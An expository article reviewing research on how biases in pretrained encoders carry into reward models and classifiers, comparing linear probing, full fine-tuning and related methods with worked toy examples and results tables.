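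These probabilities don't fully explain the reward scores. The probability of "Love" depends on the hidden state just before the word, whereas a reward head takes the hidden state at the word itself. A reward model therefore can't just reuse the old probability. Its encoder must also represent, at the word, something about how well the word answers the question. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

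The formula above also shows how a biased reward model affects the chat model trained with it. If both start from the same base model, that model's bias enters the formula twice, through π_base and through r. Keeping the chat model close to its starting point can't correct the bias that enters through r.

### Same preference data, different encoders

To isolate the encoder's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same preference pairs, LoRA settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and scored the full vocabulary with each copy.

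When the two models were trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first 4,000 of roughly 9,600 steps, then stayed about the same without closing. Each model lost part of its original leaning, as the words whose scores changed most show. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy".

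In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, the gap between Gemma and Llama shrank as the amount of data grew, while the source of the data made little difference. It took around 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap. A third encoder, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap with the others didn't narrow during training on Skywork, and it still differed clearly from Llama after the largest run.

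This is good evidence that an encoder's leaning can reach the score through a newly trained head. But the models are small, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the comparison over the course of training uses a single question. The encoders also differ in size, architecture and chat training as well as pretraining data, so the experiment alone doesn't establish which of these caused the leaning. The evidence for pretraining is the matching pattern in the two base models.

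Other studies have found similar persistence with different measurements. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) followed text-writing models through training on human feedback. The base model and its pretraining data had more lasting effects on how the models traded off competing values than the choice of feedback data or training method. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that, in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model after fine-tuning, the biases most resistant to rephrasing were also the most likely to match the base model's preferred answer.

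Reward models can also inherit preferences about writing. In an experiment in *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models ranked replies from eight chat models to 977 prompts. Those built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (a family of models derived from Llama) each ranked replies from their own family somewhat higher than the other reward models did. The effect remained when the researchers compared only reward models trained on the same preference data. It was slight, but a developer who uses a reward model to choose between suppliers' chat models should probably know about it.

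### The 630,000-pair comparison

Christian and colleagues also report a large gap between Gemma- and Llama-based reward models trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs, about six times as many as in their own largest run. Another team trained these models with a different method, so the result doesn't prove that realistic amounts of data can't remove the leaning.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, had noticed that a randomly initialised head can distort what the encoder learned in pretraining. Their solution was to keep the language head alongside the new reward head and train both on the same hidden states:

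total loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

The second term penalises the encoder for losing its ability to generate text, which could plausibly also preserve the base model's values. The experiment therefore changes the amount of data, its source and the loss together. Separating their effects would require training the same encoders on the same 630,000 pairs with and without the extra term. The original "love" and "freedom" models, the most memorable example in this research, also used this method, so they may show a stronger effect than an ordinary reward model would.

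If the extra term does preserve the base model's leanings, developers have to weigh that against the accuracy it adds to the scores on unfamiliar data. In Yang and colleagues' tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the term raised accuracy on a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless replies from 73.4% to 79.8%.

They also tried freezing the encoder and training only a small nonlinear head. Accuracy on data like the training set was 63.8%, compared with 72.1% for an ordinary reward model. They measured only accuracy, and Christian and colleagues didn't test a frozen encoder, so there is no measurement of how much of the agency or communion leaning would come through in design A.

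### Why a linear head carries the encoder's leanings

An analysis of a different problem helps to explain these results. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of a reply that isn't in the data. For a linear head on a frozen encoder, the change is

Δr = ηg × h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻)

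where η is the step size, g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order, and h_new is the hidden state of the unseen reply. The score rises if that hidden state is more aligned with the preferred reply's than with the rejected one's. The wording of the reply has no effect except through its hidden state.

A toy example shows how a reward model can inherit a preference from its encoder. Suppose one encoder gives "love" the hidden state (2, 1) and "freedom" the hidden state (1, 2), and another encoder swaps them. A training pair about an unrelated topic has h⁺ − h⁻ = (1, 0) in both. One training step on that pair raises the score of "love" twice as much as that of "freedom" with the first encoder, and half as much with the second. The difference comes from the encoders, because neither the head's starting weights nor the training pair favored either word.

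The same mechanism makes linear heads useful. Razin and colleagues compared them with a method that keeps the language head and scores a reply by how much more probable training has made it:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. Both methods can use the same network, data and Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose every preferred reply in the data is "Yes" and every rejected one is "No". With the encoder frozen, training on token probabilities changes the language head's rows for those two words but leaves the rows for "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged. Razin and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy on unseen one-token replies therefore stays at 50%. A linear reward head uses one row for all replies, so training on "Yes" also affects the score for "Sure" if the encoder gives the two words similar hidden states.

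Scoring longer replies by token probability can do worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, then reworded the replies. The linear heads still ranked every pair correctly, but the token-based scores ranked only about 2% correctly, so training had reversed the order of almost all the reworded pairs.

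The larger experiments, which used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained the whole encoder, had more mixed results. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat replies reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
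| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The linear head was better when the wording changed but the subject didn't, while token probabilities were better when models trained on chat had to judge maths and code. Razin and colleagues don't fully explain the second result.

They did rule out one explanation for the weakness of token-based scores, that the model has to learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. They trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its token-based scores were 99.3% accurate on new examples, but it couldn't write a single correct route. A model can therefore recognise correct answers without being able to write them, even when its scores and replies come from the same language head.

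None of this is evidence against label-restricted answering, because the weaker method uses the probability of the reply being judged, while Design C asks the model for a verdict and uses the probability of "Yes". Razin and colleagues also tested the "Yes" version, and their main conclusions about linear heads held for it.

### Leanings that the labels don't correct

Developers can sometimes remove a bias from a finished reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five, three of which shared a training pipeline but had different encoders or sizes. They found the direction p in the last hidden state that best separated, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it:

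h_new = h − (p · h)p

This reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It worked poorly for flattery and for sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models, which don't seem to lie along a single direction. Fein and colleagues didn't test a leaning towards agency or communion, which could belong to either group.

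Their results on length suggest that using the labels to fix a bias can produce the opposite bias. An older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to prevent this, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

The agency and communion results concern values only in a mild sense, since scoring "Freedom" above "Love" isn't malicious. They meet the standard for a statistical bias that comes from the encoder, but they aren't evidence of a persona, still less of a goal. A harmful bias also might not last as long. Preference data for chat models usually includes many pairs in which the rejected reply is harmful, so training would push directly against a tendency to reward harm, while it would do little to change a preference between love and freedom.

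That protection depends on the labels covering the harm in question, and a narrow classifier's labels cover much less than a chat model's preference data. Spam labels contain almost nothing about which dialects or opinions the filter should treat equally, so training on them may do little to remove an encoder's biases on those subjects.

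## Do pretraining biases reach classifiers?

Researchers asked whether classifiers inherit biases from their encoders before anyone compared "love" with "freedom" in reward models. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named this idea the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on a specific task after fine-tuning. They tested it and found little support. A year later, another team ran a different experiment and found that political leanings did carry over.

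Both teams used design B with RoBERTa, a 2019 model that, like BERT, attends in both directions. RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, but these are still the best controlled experiments on the subject that use ordinary classification heads.

### Four politically different encoders

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued RoBERTa's pretraining separately on four collections of text of about the same size, taken from left- and right-leaning news sites and left- and right-leaning Reddit forums. They filtered out potentially hateful passages, so the text was partisan but not openly abusive.

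They checked the effect with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa answered by filling in the blank in "I ___ with this statement". The left-leaning Reddit text caused a large liberal shift in its social score, from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small.

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and the four partisan versions on the same labelled data with the same settings. One task was to detect hate speech in a set of about 160,000 posts, and the other was to detect misinformation. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. On the hate-speech set, a model that labelled every post harmless would be right 70% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

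| Test items | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, all targets | 88.75 | 88.78 | 88.45 | 88.34 |
| Against LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Against Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| Against white people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |
| Against men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| Misinformation, all sources | 88.61 | 87.84 | 86.51 | 86.01 |
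| From CNN | 87.57 | 84.86 | 89.19 | 90.81 |
| From Breitbart | 91.30 | 80.43 | 89.13 | 84.78 |

On hate speech as a whole, the four models scored within half a point of each other and of the original RoBERTa, which scored 88.74. A developer who looked only at overall scores would miss a difference on posts about LGBTQ+ people, where the error rate was 9.81% with the left-news encoder and 11.57% with the right-Reddit one, nearly a fifth higher. Political leaning had a larger effect on misinformation detection, where both right-leaning encoders scored more than two points below the original's 88.80.

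Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models were better at detecting hate against minorities, that right-leaning models tended to be better at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people, and that each side was stricter about misinformation from the other side's media. The first conclusion has the strongest support, since both left-leaning encoders beat both right-leaning ones at detecting hate against LGBTQ+ and Black people. The other two have weaker support, since the right-Reddit model was the worst of the four at detecting hate against men, and the left-Reddit model was the worst at detecting misinformation from Breitbart.

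Some of this is probably noise from small test sets. All four results for the conservative magazine *National Review* were either 96.30% or 92.59%, which match 26 and 25 correct answers out of 27.

### The same bias without pretraining

Steed and colleagues studied biases about gender and identity. Their first task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. They deleted the pronouns from the text but kept a record of them. For each occupation they then compared true positive rates, the share of people in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly:

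ratio = true positive rate for she/her biographies / true positive rate for he/him biographies

The classifier recognised surgeons with he/him biographies about 1.3 times as often as surgeons with she/her biographies. The ratio of the she/her rate to the he/him rate was about 0.77, where 1 means that the classifier recognises both groups equally well.

The team measured the bias already in RoBERTa by comparing the probabilities it gave to sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon", after correcting for how likely each pronoun was in general. They then had a bias score for the encoder and another for the classifier for every occupation, and could change the encoder's bias to see whether the classifier's changed too.

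Reducing bias in the pretrained encoder mostly didn't change the ratios across occupations. In one test, removing the gender-related directions from RoBERTa's word vectors reduced the encoder's measured bias but left the ratios about the same. Even at 50 times the usual strength of this correction, the ratios had a correlation of 0.96 with the original ones.

They also trained a RoBERTa on the biographies from random starting weights, without pretraining. Its accuracy was lower, 80.4% compared with 86.3%, but it was biased about the same occupations in the same directions, with a correlation of 0.93. The biographies were therefore enough to make the classifier biased, even without a biased encoder.

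The second task was to find toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The bias measure was how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned a group, using 50 terms such as "gay" and "Muslim". On this measure, the correlation between the pretrained and never-pretrained models was 0.64, so pretraining made more difference than in the first task. But this result is harder to interpret because accuracy was 94.3% with pretraining and 67.4% without it.

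Steed and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each source of bias contributed. A rise of 10 percentage points in an occupation's share of she/her biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio, which would raise the ratio for surgeons from 0.77 to about 0.82. A large fall in the encoder's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%, in the opposite direction from the one the hypothesis predicts. The encoder mattered more for comments. When RoBERTa's associations with a group were one standard deviation more negative, false alarms about that group were 3.7% more common. When the share of the group's mentions that were toxic was 10 points higher, false alarms were 6.3% more common.

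When the team balanced the pronouns within each occupation in the labelled data, the pretrained model's ratios barely changed and had a correlation of 0.94 with the originals. The regression had found an association with the share of she/her biographies, but it hadn't tested the effect of changing that share. Steed and colleagues point out that resampling leaves the wording of each biography unchanged, so a model can still learn from the different ways people describe male and female surgeons.

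The study's best evidence that something does come from the encoder is a test on the comments, in which the researchers removed every mention of the identity terms from the training data. The pretrained classifier kept nearly the same biases, with a correlation of 0.93, and marked the single word "gay" as toxic. In the model without pretraining, the old pattern disappeared, with a correlation of 0.09. Since the labels no longer covered these words, the pretrained classifier must have relied largely on what RoBERTa had already learned about them.

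### Why both results can hold

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies arises because they measured different things. Steed and colleagues mainly asked whether the pattern of bias stayed the same, while Feng and colleagues looked for differences of a point or two within each group. If we apply Steed's test to Feng's results by correlating the scores of the left-news and right-Reddit encoders across all ten target groups, the correlation is 0.91. By that standard, Feng's encoders would also appear to make little difference, because all four classifiers were worse at detecting hate against men than hate against Asian people. A correlation also ignores any shift that affects every group equally.

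The interventions also differed. Steed and colleagues mostly tried to weaken a bias that the labelled data also contained. Online biographies and RoBERTa's pretraining text both reflect a world where most surgeons are men, so fine-tuning could restore whatever bias they removed. Feng and colleagues gave their encoders opposing leanings and then trained them all on the same labels, which could narrow the differences between the encoders but not create them.

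A bias can reach a classifier through pretraining or through the labelled data, and for some biases either route is enough. In the comment experiment, the bias survived when Steed and colleagues removed the identity terms from the labelled data, and much of it survived when they removed pretraining. Its pattern disappeared only when they did both. An experiment that blocks only one route can therefore find almost no change, because the bias can still enter through the other.

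The choice of measures may also have hidden some transfer. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias after Prompting* that earlier studies could have missed it because they used one measure for the pretrained model and an unrelated one for the task. Steed and colleagues chose their measures to limit this problem, but the probability a model gives to "she is a surgeon" is still a somewhat different measure from how well it recognises a surgeon's biography.

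Later writers sometimes omit these qualifications. The 2026 review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* states that biases tend to propagate when developers fine-tune a model. It credits the term "bias transfer" to Steed and colleagues, whose experiments gave the idea rather weak support.

### Large language models as encoders

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test. It first measured gender bias in three chat models, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Phi-3 Mini, with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" Each model had to choose between "women" and "men". On average, Llama assigned 78% of the probability to the stereotyped answers.

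The team then fine-tuned each model to even out the two probabilities. The training loss included the squared difference between them and a term that kept the model close to its original behaviour on neutral prompts. Llama's figure fell to 53%, and the gap between the two answers shrank by 85% to 93% in all three models.

Next they froze the untreated and treated versions of each model and trained a logistic regression on each version's hidden states (design A). The three tasks were to predict from census records whether someone had a job, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and to classify German loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. They compared the results for men and women using three fairness measures. Across three models, three tasks and three measures, the treated version was fairer in 24 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy hardly changed.

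This is direct evidence that a bias in a large model can affect a classifier on frozen hidden states, though the effect was small. The demographic parity gap, one of the three measures, is the difference between the shares of men and women who get a positive prediction. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, this gap fell from 14.6 to 13.9 percentage points. Removing most of the bias from the model's own answers therefore removed only about a twentieth of the gap in the classifier's predictions. On the income task, a logistic regression that used no language model had a larger gap than any of the frozen encoders, so most of that gap must come from the census data.

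Arzaghi and colleagues also added a copy of every training example, with the gender switched, to the labelled data. Their results for the employment task look a lot like those of Steed's comment experiment.

| Frozen encoder | No treatment | Encoder treated | Data treated | Both treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.4 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 7.5 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 |

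The numbers are demographic parity gaps in percentage points. Each treatment alone did little, but together they removed about four-fifths of the gap. In these records 51% of men and 41% of women had jobs, so a perfectly accurate classifier would have a gap of about 10 points, and a small gap isn't necessarily an improvement. But a second measure, which compares error rates, also fell much further with both treatments than with either alone.

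The pattern didn't hold for the other two tasks. On the income task, the double treatment reduced Llama's gap only from 30.2 to 28.8 points. On the credit data, which has just 1,000 records, it increased the gap for two of the three models. I think the employment result justifies repeating the experiment with both treatments on more datasets, but I wouldn't treat it as a general rule yet.

Arzaghi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with LoRA to answer "yes" or "no", which is design C. Treating the model beforehand improved the result in 23 of 27 comparisons. Two of the four exceptions were large, and both came from Llama on the credit data, where the demographic parity gap rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points and the measure that compares error rates rose from 0.13 to 0.24. The other two exceptions were tiny.

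Nobody seems to have repeated Feng's experiment with a current large model, which would involve giving copies of the model opposing leanings and then training a new classification head for each on identical labels. Ordinary web text might supply such leanings unintentionally. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) reports that C4, a web corpus used to train several major language models, leans left on social subjects such as abortion and gay rights but is fairly balanced on economic ones.

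### When a chat model gives the label

There is more evidence about chat models that return a label without further training. Sivakumar and colleagues had four of them, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, choose which of two occupations in a sentence a pronoun referred to. For each occupation, the team measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male, first from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation and then from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. Across occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

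That is less surprising than a similar figure after fine-tuning would be, because prompting doesn't change the weights. Their results by sentence type are more useful. The multiple-choice prompt reduced the average bias of Llama 3 8B from 27.7% to 7.3% when the grammar settled which occupation was meant, but when the sentence was ambiguous, the bias rose slightly, from 46.0% to 48.7%. A classifier might likewise be fair on the easy cases, which make up most tests, but rely on stereotypes when the input doesn't settle the answer.

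High accuracy can hide this kind of problem in content moderation too. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models that classified hate speech with balanced accuracies between 95.3% and 96.6%. When the researchers changed only the group named in each hateful sentence, one model, Hy4, changed its verdict on 10.5% of the sentence templates, while another, MiniMax, did so on 0.9%. For most groups, the researchers couldn't establish that a model missed more hate against that group than against the others, so many of the changes may be inconsistency rather than a steady prejudice.

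Sentiment labels also change with names. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences and asked seven models to classify the sentiment towards the person named. The labels were more positive for politicians on the left and more negative for those on the far right, and the larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. If this trend extends to new classification heads, results from RoBERTa may understate the bias in larger current encoders.

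None of these tests shows whether the bias came from pretraining or chat training, since a chat model has been through both. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) offers some evidence. It swapped the instruction data between two families of models, measured about 30 cognitive biases, and found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. But later training can also add biases. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, the share of prompts with a biased answer rose from 17.8% in the base Olmo model to 35.8% after fine-tuning.

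Bias also comes from the people who label the data. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) fine-tuned separate models on labels from Republican, Democratic and independent raters of comments on news about LGBTQ+ people. The models reproduced some of the raters' political differences on 50,000 new comments per news channel, but disagreed with each other less than the raters had.

### From a bias to a persona

Feng and colleagues used two tasks and an unaltered RoBERTa for comparison, which is fairly close to the design needed to detect a persona. Some of their results are what a conservative persona might produce. For example, the right-leaning encoders missed more hate against LGBTQ+ people and caught more of CNN's misinformation.

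Familiarity with particular kinds of text fits the results at least as well as a single political character does. An encoder trained on many left-leaning forums has processed more discussion of homophobic insults and may represent them better. Familiarity could also produce the uneven results for men and for Breitbart, which are hard to explain by a single political character. Testing a third task with no political vocabulary, such as sorting medical notes by urgency, would help to separate the two explanations.

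Researchers can also start from a known persona and look for its effect on the labels. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) instructed chat models to adopt left-wing or right-wing personas before labelling hate speech. With Llama-3.1-70B, personas were more sensitive to hate against their own side. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, left-wing personas flagged more hate speech whichever side it targeted. Because similar personas produced different biases in different models, it is hard to infer the persona from a bias.

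*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, using a balanced sample from one of Feng's hate-speech datasets. It varied the wording of the instructions and personas over 300 combinations for each model and political position, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single prompt. The personas had a modest effect compared with model size and target group. Target group also mattered more than the choice of encoder in Feng's results. The left-news encoder's scores varied by about six points between target groups, while the choice of encoder changed the score for any one group by 0.9 to 3.2 points.

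In these models, a persona was hard to detect from the labels even when the researchers had deliberately switched it on. Finding no bias in a classifier therefore helps a tester predict how it will treat people on that task, but gives very little evidence about whether its encoder contains a persona.

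## What do linear probing and full fine-tuning keep?

Design A freezes the encoder and so keeps everything in it. Design B trains the whole network, but it changes the encoder mainly where the training examples require a change. A developer who chooses design B because they distrust the encoder will therefore overwrite much less of it than they might expect. The research that explains this began as a study of accuracy in image classifiers, not misalignment.

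### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trained classifiers on one kind of image and tested them on both that kind and another. They trained one classifier to recognise objects in sketches, then tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings. For another, the training images of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, while the test images showed brown bears and polar bears. The table gives average accuracy over six training sets and ten shifted test sets.

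| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did better on familiar images and clearly worse on shifted ones. The gap was widest for the classifier trained on sketches, which got 55.5% of the other pictures right after full fine-tuning and 79.7% after linear probing. Linear probing did better on eight of the ten shifted sets, and the two exceptions were designed to resemble the training images closely. Full fine-tuning could also do better when the pretrained network was of lower quality, so linear probing's advantage on shifted images depends on good pretrained features and a large shift.

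Stopping training early didn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using accuracy on the shifted images, which a developer couldn't normally do, but full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3% on those images, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

### Why fine-tuning distorts features

A very small model is enough to show the cause. Let the whole network be

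f(x) = v · Bx

where x is the input, the matrix B is the encoder, Bx is the hidden state and v is the head. For a training example with target y, the loss is the squared error (v · Bx − y)². If we write e for y − v · Bx, one gradient step of size η makes these changes:

Δv = 2ηe Bx

ΔB = 2ηe v xᵀ

Linear probing makes only the first change, while full fine-tuning makes both. To see what the second one does to some other input u, we multiply by u:

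ΔB u = 2ηe (x · u) v

The hidden state of an input u changes in proportion to x · u, its overlap with the training input x. If u is at right angles to every training input, its hidden state never changes. Full fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs similar to the training data and leaves the features of other inputs unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

An example with one feature shows how distortion causes mistakes. Suppose the encoder computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which is the right answer for every input. The only training input is (1, 0), with target 0.6, and the head starts at zero. Linear probing raises the head to 1, which makes the model right for every input. Full fine-tuning changes both the head and the encoder. With very small steps, the head stops at about 0.67 and the feature becomes 0.90x₁ + 0.8x₂. The model now gets the training example right,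 since 0.67 × 0.90 is about 0.6. But for the input (0, 1), whose correct answer is 0.8, it outputs 0.67 × 0.8, or about 0.53.

The remedy in the last row of the table follows from the same formulas. If linear probing has already brought the head to 1, the error e is zero and full fine-tuning changes nothing. In practice, the error after probing is small but not zero, so the encoder still adapts, but less. On the animal images, probing first reduced the average movement of the hidden states for familiar animals from 0.0188 to 0.0011.

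The same measurements show how much a real network differs from the small model. Full fine-tuning moved the hidden states of the unfamiliar animals by 0.0167, only 11% less than those of the familiar ones. The difference has the predicted sign, but it is small because photographs of different bears have a lot in common, so hardly any input is orthogonal to the training data.

### A feature that the task doesn't use

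The important case for inherited dispositions is a feature that is irrelevant to the task. Suppose a spam filter's encoder outputs two numbers, one for how spam-like a message's wording is and one for how strongly the message is written in a particular dialect. For simplicity, let the input be the same two numbers, so that B starts as the identity matrix. We train on one message, with target 1 for spam, and then test on the input (0, 1), a non-spam message in the dialect.

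| Training message | Starting head | Score for (0, 1) after linear probing | Score for (0, 1) after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| (1, 0.2) | (0, 0) | 0.19 | 0.19 |

When the head starts at zero and the spam message contains no dialect, every change to the head is a multiple of (1, 0), so the head's second weight stays at zero and the dialect has no effect on the score.

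When the head starts at (0.5, 0.5), linear probing raises the first weight to 1 and stops, because the training message now gets the right score. The training data doesn't correct the second weight, so the innocent message keeps a spam score of 0.5. Full fine-tuning makes this slightly worse. Because the head already gives the dialect some weight, the change to B shifts the training message's hidden state towards the dialect, from (1, 0) to about (1.17, 0.14). This shift then raises the head's second weight to 0.52.

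In the last row, the spam message has a trace of the dialect, and linear probing ends with a head of about (0.96, 0.19). The dialect now raises the spam score because of a coincidence in one message. Full fine-tuning from the same start reaches the same score.

Neither method erases the dialect feature. Its hidden state is still (0, 1) after training on the message without dialect, and full fine-tuning on the message with dialect leaves it at about (0.05, 1.01). Whether the feature affects the score depends on the head's initial weights and on what appeared alongside the dialect in the labelled data.

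A developer can easily fix a bad starting point by starting the head at zero or by penalising large weights, as Kumar and colleagues did in most of their linear probing. Either removes the unsupported 0.5. This precaution matters more in a large model than the example suggests. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and 1,000 training examples, gradient descent can't move the head along at least 3,096 directions, so without a penalty the head keeps its random starting values in those directions.

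Correlations are harder to deal with. A penalty on large weights favors the head (0.96, 0.19) over (1, 0), because both fit the training message and the first has smaller weights. The developer would have to suspect that the dialect mattered and then add innocent messages written in it.

The encoder can create an overlap even when the labelled data doesn't. If the encoder gives two different inputs similar hidden states, a head trained on one will respond to the other. This is probably why Steed and colleagues' toxicity classifier stayed biased about identity terms that its labelled data no longer contained.

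### Probing first in larger networks

Later theoretical work gives a second reason why probing first protects the encoder, and a limit to that protection. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) studied RoBERTa on 13 text datasets. Probing first did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and shifted text. It also made the head's weights very large, because the classification loss keeps falling as the scores become more extreme, and only the head can change the scores while the encoder is frozen. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the overall size of the head's weights grew from 0.8 to 31.

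A large head keeps the encoder from changing as much because a change Δh in the hidden state changes the score by v · Δh. The larger v is, the less the hidden state has to move to produce the same change in the score. On that task, LoRA training moved the hidden states by an average of 10.6 without probing first and 4.6 with it. The drawback is overconfident probabilities, which Tomihari and Sato largely corrected by dividing all the scores by a constant. Their theory approximates fine-tuning by a single pass through the data, so it describes the start of training better than the end.

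The protection from probing first can fade over longer training. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) gave a small nonlinear network 20 correct pretrained features and 4,000 examples of a task that required 21. While the encoder is frozen, the head can't supply the missing feature, so it compensates with wrong weights on the other 20. Full fine-tuning then corrects the remaining error, which changes the old features too. Probing first did well in the early passes through the data but ended with about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning.

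Two other methods kept the old features almost intact and still learned the new one. One trains the head much faster than the encoder, and the other penalises changes to the encoder's pretrained weights. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) show that the pretrained weights also matter. In a simplified linear network, smaller initial weights in the earlier layers made it easier both to reuse old features and to refine them.

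Wrong labels also leave an error that the head can't remove. Ahn, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels*, fine-tuned four pretrained image networks after randomly changing the labels of either 10% or 90% of the training images. With 10% changed, the hidden states of images in the same class moved closer together. With 90% changed, the classes mixed together. The evidence is fairly weak because it comes from two-dimensional plots, but it matches what we would expect from the formula for ΔB, since a persistent error keeps changing the encoder.

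*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) also describes training the head first, in this case training a chat model's language head alone before training the whole model by reinforcement learning. The first stage alone increased reward only slightly, but the second stage then started with larger gains than standard training. The language head's weights did not grow as they do in linear probing, so Tomihari and Sato's explanation doesn't seem to apply here.

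Training the head first, slowing the encoder's training and keeping its weights close to their pretrained values all preserve the encoder's features. These methods don't distinguish useful knowledge from unwanted leanings, so a service can inherit both.

### Language models on unfamiliar text

The ranking that Kumar and colleagues found for images doesn't hold in general for language models. Yang and colleagues also tested their frozen and fully fine-tuned reward models on unfamiliar comparisons. With 400,000 training pairs, full fine-tuning led by 8.3 percentage points on familiar data and by 7.0 and 1.7 points on two unfamiliar tests. With 40,000 pairs, it led by 4.9, 1.7 and 0.9 points.

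Freezing the encoder therefore hurt performance less on unfamiliar data, as the theory suggests, but it never beat full fine-tuning. This is probably because the theory assumes good pretrained features, and Yang and colleagues conclude that their 2-billion-parameter Gemma didn't already have the features needed to judge which reply people prefer. Their frozen models also used a small nonlinear head, so this isn't quite a test of linear probing.

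A frozen encoder can also have good features that the head fails to use. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's hidden states. All scored 99.0% on data like their training set, but only about 23% to 30% on cleaned versions. The researchers conclude that the classifiers had learned superficial patterns rather than the meaning of the prompts. Base models and chat models gave similar results, so safety training hadn't helped. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) similarly found that probes that estimate a model's uncertainty worked well on familiar data, but almost none beat a simple baseline that needs no training on unfamiliar data.

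These failures seem similar to the case of the spam message with a trace of dialect. The hidden states may contain both the meaning of a prompt and its surface form. If either one is enough to separate the training examples, the labels don't favor a head that relies on meaning over one that relies on surface form.

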